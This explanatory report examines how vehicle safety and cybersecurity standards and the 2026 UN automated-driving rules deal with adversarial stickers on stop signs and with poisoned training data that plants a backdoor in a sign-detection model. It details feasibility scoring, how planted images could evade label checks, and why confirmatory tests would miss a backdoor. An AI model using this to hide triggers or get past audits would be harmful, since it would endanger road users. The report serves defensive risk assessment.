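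Schröder and Breier's experiment also measured the attack's time and equipment, which matter less in the poisoned-data case. Seventeen minutes and a desktop computer would earn 0 points for both. The attacker's main problem is getting planted images past the supplier and the manufacturer, which the experiment did not test. A competent developer would notice if planted images made up half of a data set.

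Mairaj ud din and Ahmed propose changing the risk formula to take account of detection:

$$R_{\text{det}}=1+I\cdot F\cdot E$$

In this formula, $E$ is the share of attacked data samples that the car's best monitor fails to flag, not the CVSS score. The paper's hidden attack and a crude one that sends random values both had a risk of 5 under the standard's matrix, but with the new term the hidden attack scored 4.91 and the crude one 1.01.

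The idea could be adapted to stickers by using a comparison between signs and a map as the monitor. If the comparison flags the altered sign on 90% of approaches, the score falls from 5 to $1+4\times0.1=1.4$, which most companies would accept. But if the fleet passes the sign 200 times a day, about 20 approaches a day go unflagged, and each could end in a collision. The formula probably lowers the score too much for partial detection when one sticker can repeat the attack all day.

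### Published tools and repeated scoring

Schröder and Breier used an existing attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software package that contains both attacks on trained models and defences. The user chooses an attack and sets how many images to poison, which labels to change and which wrong label the model should give. This is a reason to rate the required expertise as proficient instead of expert, which lowers the score by 3 points. The lower score doesn't change the baseline rating for stickers, but it does change the rating of an attack that would otherwise be just above the limit of 13 points.

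Publication can help an attacker even more by reducing the time an attack takes. In one example from Breier and Hou, the first person to defeat a chip's start-up check with electromagnetic pulses needs months and scores 27 points, which is rated as very low feasibility. Someone who follows the published procedure on the same chip needs a week and scores 11, which is rated as high. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating an attack by what it would take to repeat it from a published procedure, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. They also recommend reopening earlier decisions when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component.

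A published sticker pattern may not transfer as well as a published procedure, since it may fail on another manufacturer's car or on the same car after an update. A manufacturer could reasonably wait for a pattern that works on its own model before using the last row of the sticker table, but it would then need to look for such patterns and retest its cars regularly.

### Treating a weakness that has no patch

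When a programmer fixes a software bug, a test can usually confirm that the old attack no longer works and the faulty code is gone. Retraining a model on images of a malicious sticker may stop that sticker from working, but the attacker can use the same method to search for another that does. If the search again takes an expert less than a month, the attack scores 11 points, the same as before retraining.

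The manufacturer needs evidence to claim that the retrained model is harder to attack. Breier and Hou give no credit for a hardware defence based on a design description alone. If the same rule applied to models, stating that the developer used adversarial training would not change the score. A report that specialists had attacked the retrained model for two months without finding a working pattern might raise the time score from 4 points to 17, at least until someone develops a better search method.

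A more dependable way to reduce the risk is to make the attacker complete a second step, such as altering a map that the car compares with the signs it sees. Suppose that altering the map would alone score 17 points, because it takes up to a month, an expert, restricted knowledge and a moderate window of opportunity. Unger and colleagues add up the points when an attacker must complete two steps, which gives $11+17=28$, or very low feasibility. That sum may overstate the difficulty, since the same expert could do both jobs in the same month. Taking the higher value for each factor gives 17, or medium feasibility, and a risk of 4. Both scores assume that the manufacturer built the map independently of the model.

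A manufacturer can also avoid the risk by keeping the system away from junctions where only a sign indicates that the car must stop. It can share the financial risk through insurance, though this doesn't make the cyclist any safer. If it retains the risk on the basis of assumptions, it has to record its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. For altered signs, the claim might be that no published pattern works on the current model, and the manufacturer would have to withdraw it as soon as one did.

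A backdoor is different, because retraining from a clean starting point on trusted data can remove it completely. However, it is hard to detect, and a TARA score does not help detect it.

### The second edition and the companion documents

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still current. Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the joint ISO and SAE working group, reports in *Updates on ISO SAE CS activities* (2024) that experts presented ideas for a second edition in May 2024 and had until August to submit formal comments, which would help determine its scope. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) lists three aims: improvements to existing concepts, new concepts and additional guidance. These aims are broad enough to include trained models but don't commit the group to covering them.

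Several related documents are further along. The British standards body BSI lists ISO/SAE TR 8477 as published in 2026. This technical report covers cybersecurity verification and validation (Wooderson, 2025, in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*). A new edition of ISO 5112, ISO's guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering, is in the approval phase. ISO (2026) has published a new edition of ISO/IEC 18045, the source of the attack-potential method, but this does not automatically change the point values in ISO/SAE 21434.

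The most relevant to the two cases is ISO/SAE PAS 8475. Its publication has slipped from July 2025 to early 2026 and then beyond. DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) is an entry for a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication" in October. It develops two ideas:

- A cybersecurity assurance level determines how rigorously a company must carry out its security work. The example in Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 derives the level from impact and attack vector. If the analyst calls a sticker "physical", the level is 2 out of 4, the lowest for a severe impact. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with only three levels.
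- Targeted attack feasibility is the rating that a component should achieve once its defences are in place. The draft covers it in an annex for information only. Wooderson explains that it should help customers tell suppliers how strong a defence they expect.

A manufacturer could use the second idea to require a perception supplier to reduce the feasibility of altered-sign attacks to "low". Under the attack-potential method, the supplier would have to show that an attack scores at least 20 points. Under the attack-vector method, the supplier could meet the target without changing anything, by classifying the sticker as "physical". The contract would therefore also have to name the scoring method.

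## What the AI safety standards for road vehicles add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives suppliers a method for choosing training images, checking labels and testing a model. A customer can use a feasibility rating to specify how hard a sign detector must be to fool, but the rating doesn't include such a method. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

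### From a vehicle requirement to an assurance argument

ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, explain that engineers first design the system under ISO 26262 and allocate safety requirements to its parts. They then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the parts they build with AI. Its AI safety life cycle has these main stages:

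1. The developer turns the allocated requirements into requirements on the model, and defines its input space, meaning the scenes and image formats it has to handle (Clause 9).
2. The developer chooses a type of model and protective measures around it (Clause 10).
3. The developer specifies, builds and checks the data sets (Clause 11).
4. Testers verify and validate the model, first alone and then inside the larger system (Clause 12), and engineers analyse its safety (Clause 13).
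5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the model and, where necessary, retrains, revalidates and redeploys it (Clause 14).

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving new requirements from insufficiencies found in operation, so the stages form a loop. A separate clause covers confidence in the software that developers use to build models, which matters if someone has tampered with the training code.

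ISO uses a list of safety-related properties to make "safe" more specific. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists the model-related properties as robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. An altered road sign tests robustness, which is the ability to keep giving correct outputs when something disturbs the input, but a backdoored model can still score well on all six properties.

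The developer collects the results in an assurance argument, a structured safety case that uses evidence to argue that the AI parts are acceptably safe. The main claim might be that the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop. Narrower claims about the data, the training and the tests support it, each with its own evidence. ISO's draft of August 2024 also has headings for "assurance claim points", where the developer justifies confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. An auditor could use such a point to ask why the developer trusts the labels on the test images.

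The argument has to be specific to each project. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for a standard to give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. Two manufacturers can therefore both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and still release models that differ greatly in how well they resist stickers.

### The data set life cycle

Data sets have their own life cycle, whose phases Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analyses during the earlier phases are used to look for shortcomings in the data and lead to further requirements. A month before ISO published the document, Ullrich and colleagues criticised vehicle standards for lagging behind general AI standards on data and life cycles. The document's data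 set life cycle addresses some of that criticism.

ISO names nine properties of a safe data set: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence may be the easiest for an auditor to apply, though integrity and traceability sound the most relevant to poisoned data. Independence means preventing information from leaking between data sets through shared sources or collection methods. In the earlier worked example, a backdoored model outscored a clean one on test images held back from the supplier's delivery. Those images were not independent of the training images, so an auditor could object to them without suspecting an attack.

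Requiring a complete data set helps with the altered sign. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a complete data set as one that covers the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Stickers on signs are a plausible disturbance, so an auditor could ask how many examples of them the data set contains.

Two techniques that Abbaspour and colleagues describe for other purposes could also help to find planted images. The first detects overlap between training and test data by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short codes that are similar for similar pictures. If an attacker made a planted image by pasting a yellow square onto a picture already in the data set, the two pictures should have similar hashes but different labels. The second technique uses general-purpose image models to look for labelling errors, and it would probably flag a stop sign labelled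 "speed limit". Such software could check every image in a data set of ten million, which people could not do at reasonable cost.

However, the checking model could be wrong or compromised. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The document also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although it covers their effects on vehicle safety. A manufacturer that relies on an automatic labelling model therefore has to justify much of its trust in the model without specific guidance.

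### Attacks in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to set any requirements specifically about attackers. Its scope covers undesired behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. No clause or annex heading mentions security, attacks or tampering, and ISO's table of related publications on AI safety omits ISO/SAE 21434. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists requirements for four life-cycle phases, none of which refers to an attacker. A note or example in ISO/PAS 8800 may mention attacks, but notes and examples in ISO documents do not set requirements.

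The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 also lacks ISO 21448's explicit exclusion of cybersecurity threats. A misread stop sign could therefore count as an output insufficiency whether a sticker or the weather caused it. However, ISO/PAS 8800 could also be read as having the same exclusion because it extends ISO 21448. The first reading seems slightly better for a weakness in the model itself, because the scope covers the model's wrong outputs regardless of intent. It is less convincing for a break-in at a labelling supplier.

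Some of the general requirements still help against attacks. The developer must analyse possible insufficiencies in the data set and their root causes, and a dishonest labeller could be one. Verification must also provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is unintended functionality from the manufacturer's point of view, so an auditor could ask what the developer did to look for one, and a high score on ordinary signs would not be a sufficient answer.

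Hazard and risk analysis happens elsewhere, so someone also has to combine the safety and security analyses. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a single workflow that joins the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the TARA of ISO/SAE 21434. They apply it to a camera-based perception system and five known weaknesses of neural networks. One of these is a lack of robustness. The threats they list for it include a sticker on a vehicle that causes the model to detect an empty road, and an attacker who uploads manipulated images to the training data. They rate both risks as high and suggest adversarial training against the sticker and integrity monitoring for the data set.

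The feasibility ratings behind these results are less convincing. Pavlitska and colleagues give the sticker attack a medium rating because the attacker must be physically close, and data poisoning a high one because injection is "easy". They did not test either assumption, and a supplier that checks every label twice would make injection harder. They also exclude the training pipeline from their list of assets because, they argue, the networks' weaknesses do not directly affect it. A manufacturer using the workflow for the poisoned-data case should include the pipeline.

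ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. A new edition could state where the boundary with ISO/SAE 21434 lies.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins, who works on safety cases at the University of York, wrote the use case for BSI, the British standards body, which has the same initials as Germany's information security office. The use case follows a stop sign detector through one pass of the life cycle and deals only with errors caused by functional insufficiencies.

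The process starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If that number is $m$, and a car meets $s$ stop signs in the same distance, the permissible chance of missing any one sign is

$$p=\frac{m}{s}$$

With invented values of $m=0.01$ and $s=500$, the car may miss at most one sign in 50,000. Each sign appears in many frames, so engineers also have to decide how many detections the car needs and how far away it must start to brake. Hawkins concludes that the detector must correctly locate stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap position error at 1.2 metres.

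These become a single limit on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it places the boxes. The score must be at least 0.90, even in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The table shows what an auditor could check in the resulting records. The questions are additions for the two example cases.

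| Record | Content in the use case | Question about the altered sign | Question about the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | Weather, light, signs 10% or 50% hidden, minor or severe damage | Does "damage" include stickers, and who designed them? | Which marks must never change the reading of a sign? |
| Safety requirements | 95% of frames, score of at least 0.90 | Do the limits apply to signs under attack? | Is there a separate limit for signs with unusual marks? |
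| Data set requirements | Relevant signs, accurate boxes, balanced classes, all conditions present | How many stickered signs does the set need? | Must the supplier record who labelled each image? |
| Data set checks | About 52,000 images from German roads, random checks of the boxes | Are the stickers in the images varied? | Did anyone check the sign names as well as the boxes? |
| Development log | A YOLO detector, trained further from weights made for an automated truck | Did training include attacks? | Who trained the earlier weights, and on what data? |
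| Verification report | New test data from people outside the development team | Did testers search for the worst sticker? | Did a different supplier label the test data? |

The check on labels shows how an ordinary quality measure can miss an attack. In the use case, people check random samples to validate the accuracy of the boxes around signs, but a planted image can have a perfect box and the wrong sign name. If the checkers also looked at names, and 250 of the 52,000 images were planted, a random sample of 200 would have about a 62% chance of including at least one planted image.

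The separate verification data protect better because people outside the development team create them, but the data would contain the trigger only by chance.

Reusing the truck's weights is a reasonable way to save computing time, and Hawkins justifies it by the similarity of the driving scenes. But similar scenes do not show that the weights are free of backdoors. In the earlier language-model experiments, a backdoor weakened only slowly during further training on clean text.

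To test robustness, the testers increase a disturbance until the detector no longer meets its requirement. The selected model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. A developer could run a similar test with stickers, increasing the area they cover and using an algorithm to find the worst pattern for each size. The result would show how large a sticker must be for that algorithm to make the detector fail, though a better algorithm might do so with a smaller one.

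If the 95% requirement applies to all frames together, a detector could meet it while missing one stop sign in twenty in every frame. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of five in a row would be about three in ten million, but a sticker stays on the sign and can cause a miss in every frame. An auditor should therefore ask for separate results for each sign.

### The annex to ISO/TS 5083

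ISO/TS 5083 covers the complete automated driving system, so it can connect the model's safety with its security. In slides from March 2023, Simkin described the draft as guidance for developing and validating Level 3 and 4 vehicles, with cybersecurity considerations at every step. Annex B was then titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800. Judging by its draft title, the annex combines the AI safety life cycle with cybersecurity, which is missing from the headings of ISO/PAS 8800.

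An auditor could use the combination to require a security counterpart for each safety activity. For example, when the safety team checks that the data contain enough damaged signs, the security team would check who could have changed the labels. For the safety team's tests with faded signs, the security team would supply stickers designed to fool the car's model.

Neither the draft scope nor the annex title mentions a numerical limit for robustness. The annex probably does not set one, because it applies a document whose introduction rules out detailed requirements on acceptable risk.

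### Malicious inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety in any industry, discusses attacks directly. Like other ISO technical reports, it provides information and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the published text without deviations.

Clause 8.5 separates two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and conventional IT security standards deal with those. Others leave the software running normally but make the model compute a wrong answer. The report describes existing standards and best practices for non-AI systems as insufficient for this second kind, which includes the altered sign. The clause mentions physical stickers on objects as a proven method.

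A note limits the clause to keeping a system functionally safe in the presence of an AI-specific security threat. The clause does not address how to control the malicious action itself. A car maker could use it to justify a map comparison that stops the car at an altered sign, but would need other guidance on how to keep intruders out of a labelling company.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the developer first evaluates how an attack would affect functional safety, considering the camera, the image processing and the rest of the system. The developer also considers who could attack and who could be harmed. Omitting protection may be appropriate if attackers could harm only themselves, but this exception does not cover altering a public stop sign, which endangers other people.

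The clause then lists defences, along with evidence against several of them. The options include adversarial training and software that removes disturbances from images, but researchers have found cases where two of the image-cleaning methods, MagNet and Defense-GAN, failed. Combining several different models does not always help enough either. If a developer relies on transforming the image, for example by compressing it, the report calls for testing against expectation over transformation, a method that averages over many transformed versions of an image, as Eykholt and colleagues did for their stickers. An auditor could check whether the developer ran this test, but the clause gives no pass mark.

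Data poisoning gets only a short paragraph, which describes the injection of malicious data during training and calls the protection of learning and data collection a known issue. A later clause on verification gives a reason to take poisoning more seriously. In a trained model, the selection of training data replaces much of the specification that engineers would write for a conventional program. Someone who plants images in the training data therefore changes the specification as well as the product, and tests derived from the same data will not detect the change.

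The same part of the report warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks. A developer who retrains a model on stickered signs to make it resist stickers should therefore test it again on faded signs, snow and glare.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Wooderson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that it would build on this report and include concepts from ISO/PAS 8800. As a Technical Specification, it could turn some of the report's discussion into requirements.

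### Two proposals before the UN working party

The German information security office's guideline starts from security, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in vehicles* gives the guideline's full title as "Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive".

In the altered-sign case, a manufacturer following such a process might derive the requirement that no sticker below a certain size may keep the car from stopping, and then have testers look for stickers that do. For the poisoned data, it might require that no single labeller be able to change how the model classifies stop signs. Testers could check this by planting marked images in a copy of the data set and seeing whether the normal checks find them. An auditor could review how the requirements were derived and the test records.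 The UN agenda entry does not include a robustness limit.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists the data set proposal of September 2025 as guidance on "AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems". It could help approval authorities audit training data. To help in the poisoned-data case, an assessment would have to include label checks and access records as well as the range of scenes, because a data set can cover every kind of weather and still contain 250 planted images. This agenda entry does not mention a numerical limit either.

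### Controls from general AI security standards

Most general AI security standards overlap with the vehicle documents, but a few add something specific. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* has sections on cryptographic mechanisms and on analysing data sets and models to preserve integrity. ISO/PAS 8800 treats integrity as a property of data, and a manufacturer could use the ETSI document to choose ways to protect that integrity. ETSI's problem statement, discussed in the section on poisoning, sets out integrity problems from data acquisition to later upgrades. An auditor could use that sequence as a checklist when reviewing a manufacturer's data set safety analysis.

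The draft European standard prEN 18282 addresses attacks that almost exactly match both example cases. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks through poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. Responding and resolving matter because a manufacturer that discovers a backdoor has to know which models and cars it affects. The pretrained components covered would include the truck weights in the use case. The draft is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions, which need not include a numerical limit. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a draft.

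Another project, ISO/IEC 25959, could improve how manufacturers score stickers in a TARA. It would define an attack potential table specifically for image recognition based on deep learning, including in autonomous driving. The proposal published by the British BSI gives the example of a patch on a stop sign that makes the system read the sign as a speed limit. ISO lists the project at stage 20.60, still in preparation. Such a table could give consistent scores for access to the weights, the number of test images an attacker needs and the effort needed to produce a pattern that works outdoors. Manufacturers currently have to fit these into factors designed for other IT products.

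Wooderson and colleagues also mention ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems, which was at an early stage in August 2025.

### For and against a fixed robustness threshold

ISO/PAS 8800 already requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component, so manufacturers have to set limits. The dispute is about whether a standard or regulation should set some of them instead. The score of 0.90 in the use case is the developer's own choice. Another developer could choose 0.80 and justify it with a different argument.

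A common threshold would make such choices comparable. An authority that has never audited a model's training could compare a test result with a limit. Customers could write the limit into contracts, and a manufacturer could not save money by setting an easy target. The haze test in the use case shows that developers can measure at least some kinds of robustness repeatably.

But a limit is only useful if it applies to something connected to harm. Simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues showed that the share of frames in which an attack hides a sign is poorly connected to harm. A car could meet a limit on that share and still drive through the stop line, while a car that always stops could exceed it.

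Deriving the right number is also difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which it argues has not happened for Level 3 systems. The stop-sign calculation is simple because it covers one type of sign and one kind of error, whereas a complete system combines many models and sensors whose errors can depend on each other.

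A strict limit could make a car less safe overall. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that properties which ensure resilience to adversarial attacks "are contradictory to" those which ensure functional safety. This is true of adversarial training that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a map comparison can help with both.

A robustness limit needs a companion limit on ordinary performance, as an example with invented numbers shows. The fleet in the earlier SOTIF example fails to stop 160 times a day at one stickered sign. Suppose it also misses ten ordinary signs a day, and adversarial training cuts the failures at the stickered sign to 40 but doubles the ordinary misses to 20. The training adds ten failures every day and prevents 120 on each day when a stickered sign is in place, so it reduces the total only if such a sign is in place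 on more than one day in twelve.

Passing a test shows only that a car resisted the attacks testers tried, and attackers continue to improve afterwards. Wooderson and colleagues call security an uneven contest because manufacturers have limited time before production, while attackers have the vehicle's whole service life and need to succeed only once. A mathematical proof of safety would avoid this problem, but Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs for such complex AI systems at this stage.

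Setting the threshold on the attacker's effort would avoid some of these difficulties. A rule could require that no attack scoring below 20 points make the complete car fail to stop, using a common scoring table such as the one planned in ISO/IEC 25959. Manufacturers could meet it with any combination of training, maps and sensors. If a new public tool made an attack easier, the attack's score would fall, and a car that had passed could fail without any change to the rule. The result would still depend on the testers' skill and on somewhat arbitrary points, but it would show more directly whether someone can make the car run a stop sign.

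Thresholds for poisoned data have to work differently, since nobody can measure how a model responds to an unknown trigger. A rule could instead set the number of planted images that a manufacturer's checks must be able to detect. If a data set has $N$ images, of which $k$ are planted, a random check with a 95% chance of including at least one needs about

$$n\approx\frac{3N}{k}$$

images, provided that $k$ is a small share of $N$. For 250 planted images, this means about 620 checks in the use case's data set of 52,000, compared with the 120,000 calculated earlier for ten million images. A rule that simply required every manufacturer to check 1,000 labels would be adequate for the small data set and nearly useless for the large one. The value of $k$ should depend on how few planted images can create a working backdoor in a driving model, which the driving studies described earlier did not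 establish.

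## How the 2026 UN rules on automated driving and regional laws treat attacks

UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which the World Forum adopted in June 2026, require a manufacturer to argue that its automated driving system is safe, and they give authorities several ways to check the argument. They do not set a robustness threshold. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair told the World Forum that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

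Both instruments apply to systems of Level 3 and above. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of small four-wheeled vehicle, according to UNECE (2026).

### What the manufacturer has to show

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a summary by lawyers at the Canadian firm Bennett Jones, lists the main duties under the UN rules. The automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It must obey traffic laws, avoid collisions and bring the vehicle to a safe state when it cannot continue. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, a set of processes for managing safety over the driving system's whole life. It must also submit a safety case, with evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads.

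These duties apply within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive, such as certain road types and weather.

An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows the assessor to choose scenarios after reading the system description and the claims in the safety case. These can be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could therefore test the system on a track using a stop sign with stickers on it, but the guidance does not require this.

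The assessor may also test in simulation, and the rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Some simulators pass a ready-made list of objects straight to the planning software. These tests never run the model that reads signs, so they can't reveal a weakness to stickers. To reveal one, the simulator has to produce camera images of the stickered sign that are realistic enough for the model to make the same errors as it would on the road.

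### Comparing the car with a careful human driver

The human benchmark is probably the most useful part of the new rules for the altered-sign case, because it applies whatever caused the error. People can easily read a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A car that drives past the sign without stopping has done worse than a careful driver would, and the manufacturer can't avoid that comparison by calling the stickers a cybersecurity threat, as it could under ISO 21448.

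How strict the benchmark is depends on whether an authority applies it to each situation or to the fleet's average. The fleet in the earlier examples approaches a million stop signs a day and misses ten. Suppose someone puts stickers on one sign that the fleet passes 200 times a day, and the cars miss it 160 of those times. Suppose also that a careful human driver misses one stop sign in 10,000 (an invented figure).

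| Missed stops per day | Human drivers | Fleet, no stickers | Fleet, one stickered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one million approaches | 100 | 10 | 170 |
| The 200 approaches to that sign | 0.02 | 0.002 | 160 |

Before the attack, the fleet is ten times better than human drivers. If a road worker cleans the sign after eight hours, and traffic is even through the day, the fleet misses about 63 stops that day and still does better than the human average. But each approach to the stickered sign is 8,000 times more likely to end in a missed stop than with a human driver.

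The draft guidance may favour judging a risk by its average. SAE International proposed wording under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. A manufacturer that estimated frequency from ordinary vandalism would get a very low number. An authority could answer that an attack is foreseeable, because researchers have been publishing attacks on stop signs since 2017. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the regulation's aim as preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries.

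A safety case can also look complete without any tests of altered signs. The European Commission proposed that assessors judge the coverage of a manufacturer's tests by four items: the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. Tests with clean stop signs at junctions with cross traffic would count towards all four. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that no single item can document coverage on its own, but even together the four items don't include deliberate interference.

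A manufacturer that tried to exclude stickered signs from the ODD would still need the car to detect that it had left its ODD. A car that reads a stickered sign as "speed limit" with high confidence has no indication that anything is unusual.

The guidance is also relevant to printed instructions. Under a UK proposal, an automated driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents, who presumably include police officers. These may be lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. A system that needs a human fallback can hand over control, and a manufacturer can also use remote staff. If the car reads the sign itself, the manufacturer needs some way to tell an officer's sign from one that anybody could have printed, a check that Burbano and colleagues' robot car lacked.

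### Cyber security in the adopted rules

Sandhu and colleagues report that manufacturers must implement cyber security controls throughout the vehicle's life and maintain processes for software updates. AUTOCRYPT describes these duties as consistent with the principles of Regulations No. 155 and 156. Neither summary mentions adversarial examples or training data. The UK submitted draft provisions on cyber security and software updates to the drafting group in October 2025 (*ADS*, 2025).

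Regulation No. 155 separately covers automated vehicles in countries that apply it. The World Forum's June session amended around ninety existing regulations, mostly so that they would still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The Council of the EU's list of planned amendments omits Regulations No. 155 and 156, so the requirements of No. 155, including the list of threats in Annex 5, stayed as they were.

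At its meeting of 29 June to 1 July 2026, the UN working group on cyber security agreed to review the cyber and software provisions of the GTR. The review was also on the agenda for its September meeting, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the minutes records no result.

The GTR's own provisions matter more in countries that do not apply Regulation No. 155, including the United States, Canada and China. Where No. 155 applies, "cyber security controls" has a fairly definite meaning: a certified management system, a risk assessment that covers the listed threats, and a yearly report. A country without it has to write equivalent rules, as China has done, or decide case by case what is adequate. Such a country could base its rules on the UN working group's recommendations on cyber security and software updates. However, Annex 5 fits altered signs poorly, and a country that copied it would have the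 same problem.

Sandhu and colleagues report a new requirement that vehicles support remote termination of automated driving, and that the system stay off until somebody restores authorisation. A manufacturer that discovers a backdoor could use this function to switch off automated driving across the fleet while it retrains the model. The function is also an obvious target for attack, because an intruder who gained control of it could stop every car at once.

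### Learning on the road and learning in the data centre

The framework assumes that the software will not learn inside the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives in real time. This prevents one form of data poisoning. If a car kept learning from what it saw, an attacker could park at a junction and show it misleading scenes, and the car would act on what it learned without anyone checking it first.

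It does not address the poisoned-data case, in which planted images reach the model during development. It also does not stop a manufacturer from collecting fleet recordings, retraining the model centrally and sending out the new version. Regulation No. 156 covers that step where it applies. A session report in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that by September 2022 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval itself needs approval. In December 2025 CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, submitted a paper to clarify what the draft GTR said about AI (*ADS*, 2025).

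The backdoored model would do well in most of the checks the new rules create. It behaves normally at signs without a yellow square, so simulation, track tests and road drives would support the safety case. An assessor's confirmatory tests would not reveal the backdoor either, unless they happened to include a sign with the square.

That leaves the audit of the safety management system. Sandhu and colleagues say the duties extend along the supply chain to suppliers, software developers and service providers, and a labelling company is clearly one of these. An auditor could ask who labelled the stop signs, who checked the labels and who could change them afterwards. The manufacturer would have to answer, but the published summaries do not describe a minimum number of label checks or a duty to search for backdoors. In this respect, an authority is in about the same position under the new rules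 as under the supplier clauses of Regulation No. 155.

### What a manufacturer has to report after an attack

After a vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days in some cases, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list five kinds of reportable event. The table compares them with a vehicle failing to stop at an altered sign and with a backdoor that engineers find before anyone uses it.

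| Reportable event | Missed stop at an altered sign | Backdoor found by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Only if the car hits something | No |
| Operation outside the ODD | Only if the ODD excludes such signs | No |
| Cyber security incident | Depends on whether a sticker counts | Probably |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Only if the car brakes hard or swerves for other traffic | No |
| Unauthorised modification | No, since nobody altered the car | Arguable, since the manufacturer installed the model itself |

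A car that runs an altered stop sign at an empty junction may therefore produce no prompt report, depending largely on what counts as a cyber security incident. At a quiet junction, cars could run the sign many times before the first collision.

Draft guidance on that point changed during 2026. An earlier version gave the example "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the car's computers). UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace this example with any identified cyber security threat to such a unit, and to delete another example, "ADS control channel manipulated".

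The proposed wording is wider because it doesn't require a successful attack. A manufacturer that found a backdoor in a model running on such a unit would have identified a threat and would have to report it, even if nobody had ever shown a car the trigger. The change helps less with the sticker, which leaves the computer intact, so a manufacturer could still argue that no such unit is under threat, as it could from the definition of cyber security in Regulation No. 155.

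The proposal also requires reporting to align with Regulation No. 155 where that regulation applies. In Germany, for example, the report should agree with the manufacturer's yearly report under No. 155. A manufacturer that sells the same backdoored model in Germany and Canada could have two overlapping duties to report it in Germany. In Canada, where No. 155 does not apply, it might have only those duties that the government adopts from the GTR.

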